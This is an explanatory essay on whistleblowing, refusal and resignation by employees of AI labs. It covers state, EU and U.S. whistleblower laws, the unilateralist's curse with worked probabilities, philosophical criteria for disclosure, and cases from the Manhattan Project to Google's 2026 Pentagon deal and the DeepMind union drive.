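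Those existing rights, set out in section 740 of New York's Labor Law, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, are better than California's in several ways. They cover former employees and individual contractors as well as current staff. To be protected, these workers need a reasonable belief that the employer is breaking a law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", and the danger doesn't have to involve a minimum number of deaths. The law protects people who refuse to take part in the dangerous activity as well as those who report it. It also counts a threat to contact immigration authorities as retaliation, which may reassure an employee on a visa, though the law doesn't extend the visa if the job ends.

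In return, an employee must normally tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem before going to a public body. Exceptions include imminent danger, a reasonable fear that the company will destroy evidence, and a reasonable belief that the supervisor already knows and won't act. An employee who suffers retaliation has two years to sue. A court can order reinstatement, lost pay and legal fees, and punitive damages if the retaliation was wilful. It can also order the employee to pay the company's legal fees if the claim had no basis.

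Illinois explicitly protects AI whistleblowers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026 with the approval of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. The bill, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has a whistleblower section that closely follows SB 53. It requires the same anonymous channel and allows reports to the same kinds of recipient, plus the state's emergency management and homeland security agency, but it omits SB 53's rules on burden of proof, legal fees and court orders. The act also creates no private right to sue over violations, so an employee who lost their job would probably have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act.

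The general act reduces this loss because it already protects any employee who tells a government agency or a supervisor about a substantial and specific danger. Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among states, most of which protect only reports of illegality, but Illinois is also an exception. SB 315 also adds a line to the general act that forbids retaliation against an employee who discloses a violation of SB 315 in good faith. The line doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure, so METR thinks it may protect an employee who goes to the press. Neither SB 53 nor New York's law offers this protection.

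### The European Union and Congress

The EU has closed the gap mainly by outlawing more kinds of dangerous conduct. Its Whistleblowing Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law, and the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks. A lab that ignores such a risk may be breaking the law before anyone is hurt. Employees can report to the European AI Office through an online tool, and the office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's requirements for these developers in August 2026.

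OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have also signed a code of practice that explains how to comply. According to METR's summary, signatories commit to tell staff about their whistleblower policy every year and to promote a healthy risk culture, for example by not retaliating against people who report severe risks to the authorities. These are company commitments, though. Employees' enforceable rights come from the Directive and depend on having a contract under EU law, so a Google DeepMind researcher on a British contract doesn't get them. The Directive also protects family members. The Institute for Law & AI regrets that SB 53 has no such protection, since couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

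U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would protect AI employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. They could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and those who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. Including national security could matter in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, because a cyberattack on a software platform may not endanger anyone's health or physical safety.

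The bill was still in a Senate committee in June 2026. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote because Congress has to pass some version of the defence bill. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. None of these had become law by late August.

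### An employee whose safety tests stop early

Suppose an engineer at a large frontier lab tests whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The plan allows three weeks for this, but her managers stop the testing after one week so that the model can launch on time. She thinks the remaining tests might have found something serious.

If she works in San Francisco and the lab's safety framework committed it to the full set of tests, the managers have probably broken SB 53. If the company then publishes a report implying that the tests were complete, that misleading statement may be a second breach. She can report either breach, and so could a colleague in marketing who learned of it.

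If the framework left the length of testing to the managers, she can report only a danger. Her job probably makes her a covered employee, but she still needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial. Unfinished tests mainly show that nobody knows how dangerous the model is, so she would have a much better case if the first week had produced alarming results. The law therefore protects her least when the company stops testing before it finds anything, which is also when outsiders would most need to hear from her.

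An employee with a concern could use the company's anonymous channel, tell California's Attorney General, or do both. If she reports a breach of the law, the state can seek a penalty. If she reports only a danger, the Institute for Law & AI finds no clear mandate for the Attorney General to intervene. California's Office of Emergency Services receives companies' own incident reports but has no clear power to make them change course. The lab could still release the model on schedule, even if she met every condition of SB 53 and kept her job.

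If she worked in the lab's New York office, she could be a contractor rather than a covered employee, and she would not need to predict more than 50 casualties. She would normally have to complain to a supervisor first, but since her managers ended the tests, she could argue that they already knew and would not change their minds. The danger would still have to be specific, so a lack of test results would weaken her case here too. From January 2027 she could also report the lab for breaking its framework, which would violate the RAISE Act. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The new state office's public reporting system would be less useful because it is for critical safety incidents, and a cancelled test isn't one.

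Suppose the lab fires her a month later for poor performance, and a court is sure her report played some part but thinks it 60 per cent likely that the lab would have fired her anyway. In California she should win, because the lab must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and 60 per cent falls short. In New York she could well lose, because section 740 accepts other grounds for the dismissal as a defence and sets no higher standard of proof for the lab. She can therefore prove retaliation more easily under California's law, although she would qualify for protection more easily under New York's.

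### How broad the protection should be

Supporters of broader protection argue that the people best placed to notice a danger are often not covered by the law, such as a contractor hired to probe a model or an engineer on another team. An employee may also have good reason to think a model is dangerous without knowing whether it threatens 30 people or 3,000, and where the law sets a high threshold, misjudging the number could end their career. The Public Press found that federal laws for three other safety-critical industries, aviation, motor vehicles and railways, protect contractors as well as employees, and cover reports of safety hazards even when no law has been broken.

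Whistleblower laws may benefit companies too. Koch told Transformer that these laws tend to push companies to improve their internal channels, so that senior managers hear about problems earlier. An employee who trusts the internal channel also has less reason to take documents to a journalist.

The labs' main objection is that whistleblowers could expose trade secrets. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied on this ground against laws that contain whistleblower protections. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, told the Public Press that if too many people qualify, the number who might use the protections unfairly "goes really high". A leaked report could also harm security if it explained how a lab protects its model weights or how to get dangerous help from a model.

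These are good arguments against protecting every disclosure to the public, but much weaker ones against letting more people report more kinds of danger to a regulator. The laws in force already limit who may receive a report, and a contractor's report to an attorney general exposes no more than an employee's. The risk then depends on whether the agency can keep reports confidential. SB 53 sets no confidentiality requirement for reports to the Attorney General. Illinois legislators tried to exempt employees' reports from freedom-of-information requests, but the exemption refers to section 30 of the act, and the whistleblower provisions are in section 20. This looks like a drafting error, and it could mean the exemption doesn't cover those reports.

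Mistaken reports are harder to avoid, because real dangers are probably much rarer than false alarms. Suppose employees notice something worrying on 1,000 occasions, and 20 of these involve a real danger. If they report 80 per cent of the real dangers and only 10 per cent of the false alarms, an agency receives 16 sound reports and 98 mistaken ones. A mistaken private report takes up some of investigators' time and irritates the lab, while a mistaken public accusation can damage a company or a colleague before anyone checks it. To pick out the 16 sound reports, the agency needs people who can read a safety evaluation and see what is missing. The Institute for Law & AI wants California to give both the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services access to that expertise.

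## Acting on one's own judgment: how well-meant dissent can misfire

When an employee publishes a secret instead of reporting it to an agency, nobody else reviews the disclosure first, so one person's mistake can be enough to cause harm.

Suppose five researchers at a lab discover an easy way to strip the safeguards from a widely used AI model. Publishing the method might force companies to fix the weakness, or it might help criminals. Four of the researchers decide that publishing would do more harm than good, but the fifth disagrees and posts the method online. This is unilateral action, in which one person or a small group acts without the agreement of others who share the same goal.

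### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that acts any one member of a group can take alone happen too often, even when everyone is trying to do good. The name comes from the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

In their model, *N* people can each take an action whose true value to the common good is *V*, which none of them knows. Each person's estimate is *V* plus a random error, independent of everyone else's, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Each person acts if their own estimate is positive. If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, any one person acts with probability

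*p* = Φ(*V*/σ),

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls below a point *x* standard deviations above its average. The chance that at least one person acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If a harmful act has *V* = −1, and σ is 1, then *p* is Φ(−1), or about 16 per cent. The chance that somebody acts is 58 per cent with five people and 82 per cent with ten. More accurate judgment, with σ at 0.5, would cut the chance for five people to 11 per cent.

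Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. The average of the estimates is a good guide to *V* and improves as the group grows. But whether the act happens depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be further from the truth in a larger group. Beneficial acts don't have this problem, because it doesn't matter if most people are too cautious as long as one person acts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes this as the flipside of the curse, because if a single state learns how to align AI and shares the answer, others are likely to adopt it.

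Bostrom and colleagues give the physicist Joseph Rotblat as a possible real case. In 1939 Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it used, which made an immensely powerful bomb conceivable. He decided to tell nobody, and other physicists may have done the same. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off Britain's own project. Although he had meant well, he later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated how likely the United States was to use the bomb offensively.

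### Remedies for someone sworn to secrecy

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position hold back just enough to offset the excess of action. They suggest several ways to do this, most of which are harder under a confidentiality agreement.

The obvious remedy is for the five researchers to talk to each other before acting. If they average their estimates, the standard deviation of the error falls from 1 to about 0.45, and they take the harmful act about 1 per cent of the time instead of 58 per cent. But a lab employee may not know which colleagues have noticed the same problem, and anyone she asks may remember the conversation if the story later leaks. If she asks an outsider, she may already be making the disclosure she is unsure about. An independent organisation of the kind the Right to Warn signatories wanted could give her somewhere to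 test her judgment before going public.

People can also accept the group's decision, even if they privately disagree. A majority vote among the five would approve the harmful act about 3 per cent of the time. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would bring the figure back down to 16 per cent. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss the dangers. The pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. But an employee can't easily put a secret to a vote, and if she defers to the existing authority at a lab, she may be deferring to the managers whose decision worries her.

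A person who can't consult anyone can still imagine the vote, and act only if she thinks most of the others would approve. She could also set a higher threshold for her own estimate before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculated this threshold for a case in which σ is 1 and the values of possible acts are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Two people should each act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four only if it exceeds 1. For four people and *V* = −1, that threshold cuts the chance of the harmful act from 50 to 9 per cent, while a beneficial act with *V* = 1 still goes ahead 94 per cent of the time. Using a higher threshold requires no communication, but the employee has to guess how many other people know what she knows, which may be difficult in a secretive lab.

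Anyone imagining this vote must decide who gets to take part. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among people able to act can exclude those who thought the act unwise and so never acquired the ability. A poll of a lab's current staff could have the opposite bias. It would probably favour the lab, because people who consider the lab reckless may have resigned or never applied. Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone the act would affect, which for a frontier model could mean most of the world.

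Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret government study of the Vietnam War. Most officials with clearance to read the documents presumably thought that leaking them would do harm, so a vote among them would have gone against it. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case as an objection to their own principle of conformity, and reply that a wider group of voters might have supported Ellsberg. They add that people may remember successful mavericks better than unsuccessful ones. Their most important concession is that if other pressures already discourage people from acting alone, the unilateralist's curse may bring the amount of unilateral action closer to the right level.

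### When fear already holds people back

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post written in reply, argues that those other pressures are strong. People who defied a group have been executed, imprisoned, sued or denied promotions, and most people find it hard to disagree with their friends. On this view, a general principle of conformity would only add to the obstacles to dissent.

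Suppose speaking out brings a personal loss *c*, measured in the same units as *V*, and each person acts only if the estimated benefit exceeds it. Then *p* becomes Φ((*V* − *c*)/σ). With σ = 1, if a disclosure has a benefit of *V* = 1 and brings a personal loss of 2, each person makes it only 16 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent if there were no loss. The table gives the chance that at least one person makes the disclosure, also with σ = 1.

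| People who know | Beneficial, no cost | Harmful, no cost | Beneficial, cost of 2 | Harmful, cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 5 | Over 99% | 58% | 58% | 0.7% |
| 10 | Over 99% | 82% | 82% | 1.3% |

If beneficial and harmful disclosures are equally common, fear does some good when five or ten people know the secret, because it prevents more harm than benefit. When only one person knows, fear does far more harm than good, lowering the chance of a beneficial disclosure by 68 percentage points and the chance of a harmful one by only 16. Legal protection should therefore matter most to an employee who is nearly alone in knowing about a danger.

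This calculation leaves out what the whistleblowers themselves lose. It also assumes that everyone has the same amount to lose, when the person who speaks may be the richest or angriest rather than the one with the best evidence.

Fear also makes silence less informative. Suppose a disclosure is equally likely to have a value of 1 or −1, and an employee's own estimate is 1.5. She can then be 95 per cent confident that it would do good. She learns that two colleagues have independently considered disclosing and stayed silent. If they would have spoken up whenever they thought it worthwhile, their silence should lower her confidence to 42 per cent, and she should keep quiet too. But if fear would have kept each of them silent unless their own estimate was above 2, her confidence should fall only to 93 per cent. She would need to learn of 18 such frightened colleagues before concluding that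 the disclosure was more likely to do harm than good.

A commenter on the forum post wrote that most people who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers had been involved in the conduct the papers revealed. If so, Ellsberg could infer little from their silence about whether a leak would serve the public. An employee whose colleagues all hold valuable shares in the lab has a similar reason to discount their silence.

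### Shared mistakes and single vetoes

The 58 per cent figure holds only if the five people make independent errors, but colleagues at a lab attend the same meetings and rely on the same test results. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of the five takes the harmful act falls to about 41 per cent. If everyone makes exactly the same error, the chance is 16 per cent, the same as for one person, whatever the size of the group.

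Correlated errors weaken the curse but also make talking to colleagues less useful. When errors are independent, five people who average their estimates take the harmful act about 1 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, they take it about 10 per cent of the time. A worried researcher may therefore learn more from one outside expert than from four people on her own team. Another reader of the forum post suggested "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which is good advice here because pooling judgments helps a group more when its members formed them separately.

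The unilateralist's curse also applies to withholding information. Bostrom and colleagues show that when any one person can block an action, the most pessimistic person decides. Suppose a safety finding must pass through five managers to reach the board, and the true value of passing it on is *V* = 1. If each manager estimates that value independently, with an error of σ = 1, each has a 16 per cent chance of stopping the finding, and there is a 58 per cent chance that it never reaches the board. A manager who buries a finding acts as unilaterally as an employee who leaks one. An employee who goes around that manager to the board gives the group a chance to make a decision that the manager had made alone.

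An agreement that needs every lab's consent has the same weakness, because the lab with the lowest opinion of it can block it.

Releasing a model can be unilateral too. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) argued that a large technology company can bring an innovation to so many people at once that governments may struggle to regulate it away. He wanted such companies to allow for the curse instead of relying on their first judgment of the costs and benefits. If several labs could each release a dangerous capability, the most optimistic one will probably release it first. An employee who objects may then be resisting a unilateral act by the employer, even if the objection is also unilateral.

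### Confidential reports and published methods

Armstrong accepts the theory but thinks that institutions already control the curse in much of ordinary life. For example, he thinks a researcher whose computer search has found a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because drug development has many later stages designed to catch such problems. He thinks the curse matters most for rare catastrophes, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he described future AI as fitting all three categories.

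A confidential report to a regulator resembles passing on the drug, because someone else will examine it before acting. Publishing a dangerous method skips every later stage. Let *q* be the probability that a disclosure does good worth *G*, and suppose that otherwise it does harm worth *L*. Making it is worthwhile on average if

*q* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

Suppose a confidential report could do 10 units of good or 1 unit of harm, while publication could do the same good or 100 units of harm. For the expected good to exceed the expected harm, an employee would need to be only about 9 per cent sure that the report would help, but about 91 per cent sure that publication would. These numbers are illustrative, but the difference in required confidence is the reason to treat the two acts so differently.

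A confidential report also leaves other options open. If the regulator ignores it, the employee can still go to the press a month later, whereas an employee who publishes a method cannot take it back from everyone who has copied it. Waiting can do harm too, perhaps unacceptable harm if the lab plans to release the model the next day. Even a reversible act can be damaging. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, he returned within days, but only after a struggle that harmed the company.

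If a false public accusation contains no dangerous details, the accused lab can correct it by publishing evidence, but perhaps not before a rival has reacted. In an assurance problem, where each lab holds back only if it expects the others to, a false claim that one lab has broken an agreement could lead a second to resume racing. The first lab would then have a good reason to race as well, and proving the claim false might not restore restraint.

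The effect of disclosing a dangerous method depends largely on who already has it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) uses the term "counterfactual possession" for the extent to which attackers and defenders would have obtained the same knowledge without publication. If criminals already use a method that strips a model's safeguards, publishing it gives them little and may alert companies that could defend against it. If only the lab knows the method, publishing it teaches attackers a lot and the lab's own engineers nothing. Other labs with the same weakness would benefit, but an employee could warn them or a regulator privately.

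In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which until then probably only four governments had known. Bostrom and colleagues report that its staff thought secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, and that challenging it was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb. The staff had pieced the mechanism together on their own, which suggests that a determined government could have done so too. But they could have argued against nuclear secrecy without printing the design, and most employees who want to expose a lab's recklessness can likewise do so without publishing technical instructions.

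From all this it follows that an employee can defend acting alone if:

1. She still expects the disclosure to do good after asking how many others could have made it, and whether they kept quiet out of disagreement, fear or ignorance.
2. Her evidence does not rest on an assumption that she merely shares with her colleagues, or someone independent has checked it.
3. She tells the smallest audience able to deal with the danger in time.
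4. She leaves out anything that could help someone cause harm, unless those people already have it or defenders urgently need it and she can't reach them privately.

A confidential report can meet these conditions on modest evidence. Publishing a dangerous method will rarely meet them at all.

### De George and Davis on whistleblowing

Many philosophers assume that employees owe their employer some loyalty and that whistleblowing therefore needs a justification. Others see a job as an exchange of labour for money that creates no such duty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* explains. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022), whistleblowing through the media raises more ethical questions than reporting to the organisation itself or to a supervisory authority. *Theories of whistleblowing* (Ceva and Bocchiola, 2019) discusses one family of views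 that treats whistleblowing as an extraordinary act of conscience and another that treats it as a routine duty that helps an organisation correct itself. The routine view fits an internal report about a missed safety test much better than it fits a leak.

Richard De George devised well-known criteria for public disclosures about unsafe products. In the version Lee quotes in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, engineers may go public if the product will do serious harm, they have told their superiors, and they have exhausted every internal channel up to the board. They have a duty to go public only if they also have documents that would convince an impartial observer and "strong evidence" that publicity will prevent the harm. De George's 1990 version, summarised in *The De George Criteria*, requires only a reasonable chance of success.

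De George permits an engineer to go public without evidence that would persuade an outsider. The unilateralist's curse suggests that this is too lenient, because when many people could go public, the one who does may well be the one whose evidence has misled them. De George also requires the engineer to try every internal channel first, which gives each manager along the way a chance to bury the concern.

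His criteria also leave out the harm that the information itself could do. This omission matters little for a car with faulty brakes, but a great deal for an AI model that gives expert advice on making a weapon, because disclosure could help someone make one. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, comes closer to what a lab employee needs. She argues that unauthorised disclosure of classified state information can be justified if it is suitably constrained and reveals something that the public ought to know and deliberate about.

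Michael Davis objected that the standard theory, of which De George's is a leading version, does not fit what whistleblowers do. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), he tested an alternative on the testimony of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had raised concerns about the space shuttle's O-ring seals months before *Challenger* exploded in 1986. Boisjoly testified to the commission that investigated the disaster, when it was too late to save the crew. If the ability to prevent harm creates the duty to speak, it is hard to explain why he would have had a duty to testify. Davis instead derives the duty "from complicity in wrongdoing", as quoted in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*.

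Oxford University Press' *Chapter 7 Self Quiz* lists Davis's conditions. People have a duty to disclose if they voluntarily belong to a legitimate organisation, learned the information through their work for it, and believe it is doing something seriously wrong. They must also believe their own work will contribute to the wrong unless they reveal it publicly, and these beliefs must be justified and true. An employee can check whether her belief is justified, but the curse arises because she often can't know whether it is true until later.

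The two philosophers disagree most clearly about disclosures that will probably fail. De George counts both a low chance of success and a heavy personal sacrifice against a duty to speak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Tyler Shultz, who reported the blood-testing company Theranos to a regulator and whose family then spent hundreds of thousands of dollars dealing with the company's lawyers. Davis's duty does not depend on success, since the aim is to stop taking part in a wrong. But it applies only to current insiders, so it would not cover Daniel Kokotajlo's criticism of OpenAI after he resigned, however useful the criticism was to the public.

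The engineer whose managers stop her safety tests after one week of a planned three has a good case for reporting her worry confidentially, even on incomplete evidence. Few people know the tests were cut short, and a confidential report would do little harm if she proved wrong. De George would not oblige her to go public, because unfinished tests are unlikely to convince an impartial observer. Davis might, if the company will use her partial results to present the model as safe and she has good reason to think that doing so is seriously wrong. But if she withdrew her results and resigned, her work would no longer contribute to the launch, and Davis's reason for requiring her to speak would largely disappear, although the danger would remain.

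## Refusing work and resigning: when it slows a lab and when others take over

If the engineer withdrew her results and resigned, her managers could ask a colleague to finish the tests, hire someone new, or launch without the tests. How much she slowed the lab would depend largely on how quickly someone else could do her job. The replacement effect is the part of a refusal's impact that is lost when another person or company does the work.

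### A worked example

Suppose one researcher's work accounts for 1 per cent of a lab's progress. If she stops and nobody takes over, the lab will be 3.65 days behind after a year. Her manager will normally find a substitute well before then.

| Time after she stops | Who does her work | Share of her output replaced | Delay to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–3 | Nobody | 0% | 0.9 days |
| Months 4–6 | A colleague from a less urgent project | 80% | 0.2 days |
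| Months 7–12 | A new hire | 90% | 0.2 days |

The lab ends the year about 1.3 days behind, so replacing her has cancelled 65 per cent of her impact. If the new hire is as good as she was from the second year on, the delay does not grow any further.

Resigning may delay one lab without delaying the field. If the employee who resigned takes the same job at a rival of the same size, she could move that lab forward by up to 3.65 days in her first year, while her old lab loses 1.3 days. Her protest could therefore speed up AI development overall.

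A resignation slows a lab more when few people can do the job, because the position stays empty longer. Google DeepMind's London researchers seem to be hard to replace in this way. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that losing staff is a major worry for the company, which has made no layoffs in London in years.

The delay is also greater when people leave together. Ten such researchers leaving at widely spaced times would delay the lab by about 13 days in total. If all ten left at once, colleagues could not cover for them without abandoning equally important work. The delay would then be about 20 days, if replacements arrived evenly over the year and each was 90 per cent as productive as the person they replaced.

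Damage to recruitment can last the longest. If a public resignation leads five strong candidates to turn the lab down, and the lab fills those posts with people 90 per cent as good, it loses another 1.8 days every year, which is more than it lost from the resignation itself.

### Rotblat and the Manhattan Project

Joseph Rotblat feared a German atomic bomb and helped start Britain's bomb project. In 1944 he joined its American-led successor, the Manhattan Project, at Los Alamos. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb, and he left at Christmas. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. It employed more than 100,000 people and tested a bomb seven months after he left. There is no sign that his departure delayed it.

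Few of Rotblat's colleagues knew why he had left. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed not to discuss his reasons. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He wrote in 1985 that some of those who stayed were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some expected it to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers.

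Staying to object was no more effective than leaving in the short run. In July 1945, Leo Szilard and about 70 other scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering public terms of surrender. The petition did not reach Truman before the attack on Hiroshima.

Rotblat had far more influence later. In 1957 he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in private. At a 1962 conference, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, tamper-proof instruments to detect underground nuclear tests, which would have let each side check on the other without admitting many inspectors. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. His resignation gave him unusual moral authority, but he did not need to resign to do this work, since Szilard, who had stayed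 on the Manhattan Project, also took part in Pugwash.

### Project Maven

Google's staff succeeded much faster in 2018, when they opposed Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage programme. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against it, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*, and several resigned. Google let the contract expire and pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

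The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* (2019) reported that the Pentagon had replaced Google with Palantir, a data-analysis company with close ties to the military. The programme later produced Maven Smart System, a platform described in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. According to Lawfare, its software reportedly supported the American war against Iran and the capture of Venezuela's president in the first half of 2026. Nobody knows whether Google would have built the system sooner or better. FedScoop reported that Jack Shanahan, the general who had run Maven, attributed Google's withdrawal to a lack of transparency about the project. He took this as a lesson in explaining such work better, and did not suggest doing less of it.

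The protest had a longer effect on Google. The pledge lasted almost seven years, until February 2025, when Google removed it, citing global competition for leadership in AI. The company had already begun to return to defence work by then, winning a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in December 2022. Three years after that win, its Gemini chatbot powered a new Pentagon AI service. The staff had kept Google out of most military AI for several years, but the Pentagon could buy what it wanted from other companies.

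### The 2026 letter

In April 2026 Google was negotiating to supply Gemini for classified military work. Hundreds of its AI researchers asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported that the organisers counted more than 600 signatures, over 20 of them from directors and vice presidents. About a third of the signers withheld their names for fear of retaliation. The group argued that Google could not see how the military used its models on a classified network, so no promise about acceptable uses would be enough.

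The next day, Google confirmed the deal, which lets the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". The contract includes wording against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said it does not oblige the Pentagon to respect those limits. The government can also ask Google to adjust the models' safety settings.

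Far fewer people signed than in 2018, though the total later reached about a thousand. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had since weakened the staff, and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists people once used to organise. OpenAI and xAI had also agreed to similar terms, so Google's managers could argue that refusing would lose the company business without depriving the Pentagon of anything. Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon responded by ordering the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. The replacement effect can therefore discourage a company from refusing work, as it does an employee.

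Protest had some effect at OpenAI. Its Pentagon deal led to dissent among staff, a customer boycott and the resignation of at least one senior employee. Sam Altman apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and promised to renegotiate parts of it, but OpenAI kept the contract.

In February, two months before the letter, Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, although its entry had advanced. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records showing that the decision followed an ethics review, while Google officially blamed a lack of resources. Reviewers with a formal role in the decision apparently managed to stop a military project, which the letter's 600 signatories failed to do. But the reviewers were judging a single purpose-built weapon, which is easier to turn down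 than a general contract, and other companies remained in the contest.

### The DeepMind union

In May 2026, staff at DeepMind's London office tried a more organised approach by seeking union recognition. Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that 98 per cent of the votes cast by Communication Workers Union members there backed the bid. The office's other employees had not voted.

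Campaigners wanted Google to restore its 2018 pledge, create an independent ethics body and give each employee the right to refuse a project on moral grounds. They also planned research strikes, in which staff would stop work on core products such as Gemini.

A right to refuse would let employees follow their conscience without losing their jobs, but the manager could give the task to someone willing. The substitute might even start sooner, because people would declare their objections early. A research strike would make substitution hardest, because many people with scarce skills would stop work at once. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that leverage had always meant "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough" that the company would give them up.

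Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a state-backed conciliation service, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). If the talks failed, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body, to order recognition. Google described the unions' request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday", according to a statement quoted in Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

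That description matters because DeepMind now argues that staff can negotiate over those subjects but not over which contracts the company accepts. It has a strong case under British law, because a union recognized through the statutory route can bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but over anything else only if the employer agrees. So the staff could win their vote and still have no right to refuse military work.

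The vote, covering about 1,200 people, had not yet taken place at the start of December 2026. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reported that Google had meanwhile let a different union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices after a new law gave unions access to workplaces. The campaign had not won the right to refuse, the ethics body or an end to the Pentagon contract. A large strike did not seem close. Sofia Liguori, the engineer who resigned from DeepMind in October, told Steinhorn, "I'm not saying we are close to a strike."

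Liguori had already gone on strike alone the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday to stop work, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). Her job was to help electricity grids waste less power, so her absence slowed a project she thought worthwhile and did not affect the military work. She had more effect by publicising Google's lifetime ban on criticism.

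### Safety researchers who resigned

When a safety researcher resigns, the lab loses safety work first, so the public should usually hope that the lab finds a good replacement. The resignation slows the lab's progress on capabilities only if managers will not release a model until someone has finished the departing researcher's safety work.

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023, but Fortune later reported that the team never received it. OpenAI dissolved the team after Leike and its other leader, Ilya Sutskever, left. Leike joined Anthropic and continued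 similar research there.

Eleven days after Leike's public criticism, OpenAI announced a board safety committee. Altman was a member until September 2024, when the company said the committee would have the power to delay releases. This was a real change in policy, and Leike's criticism probably contributed to it. The change can't be attributed to his criticism alone, because OpenAI was also dealing with the dispute over its exit agreements when it announced the committee.

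Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready, and that he wanted to publish more freely. OpenAI also disbanded his team. In January 2026 he launched AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier labs. Like Rotblat, he may influence relations between rivals more through the organization he started after leaving than by withholding his work.

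In February 2026, researchers left both OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week (Barrett 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, warned in a public letter that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and other connected crises. He wrote that people at the company constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He did not name a decision that Anthropic should reverse, and the company announced no change in response. A rival would have learned from the letter that a senior person was unhappy, but not whether Anthropic had broken a promise. Jacob Coxon's resignation seven months later drew a much bigger response.

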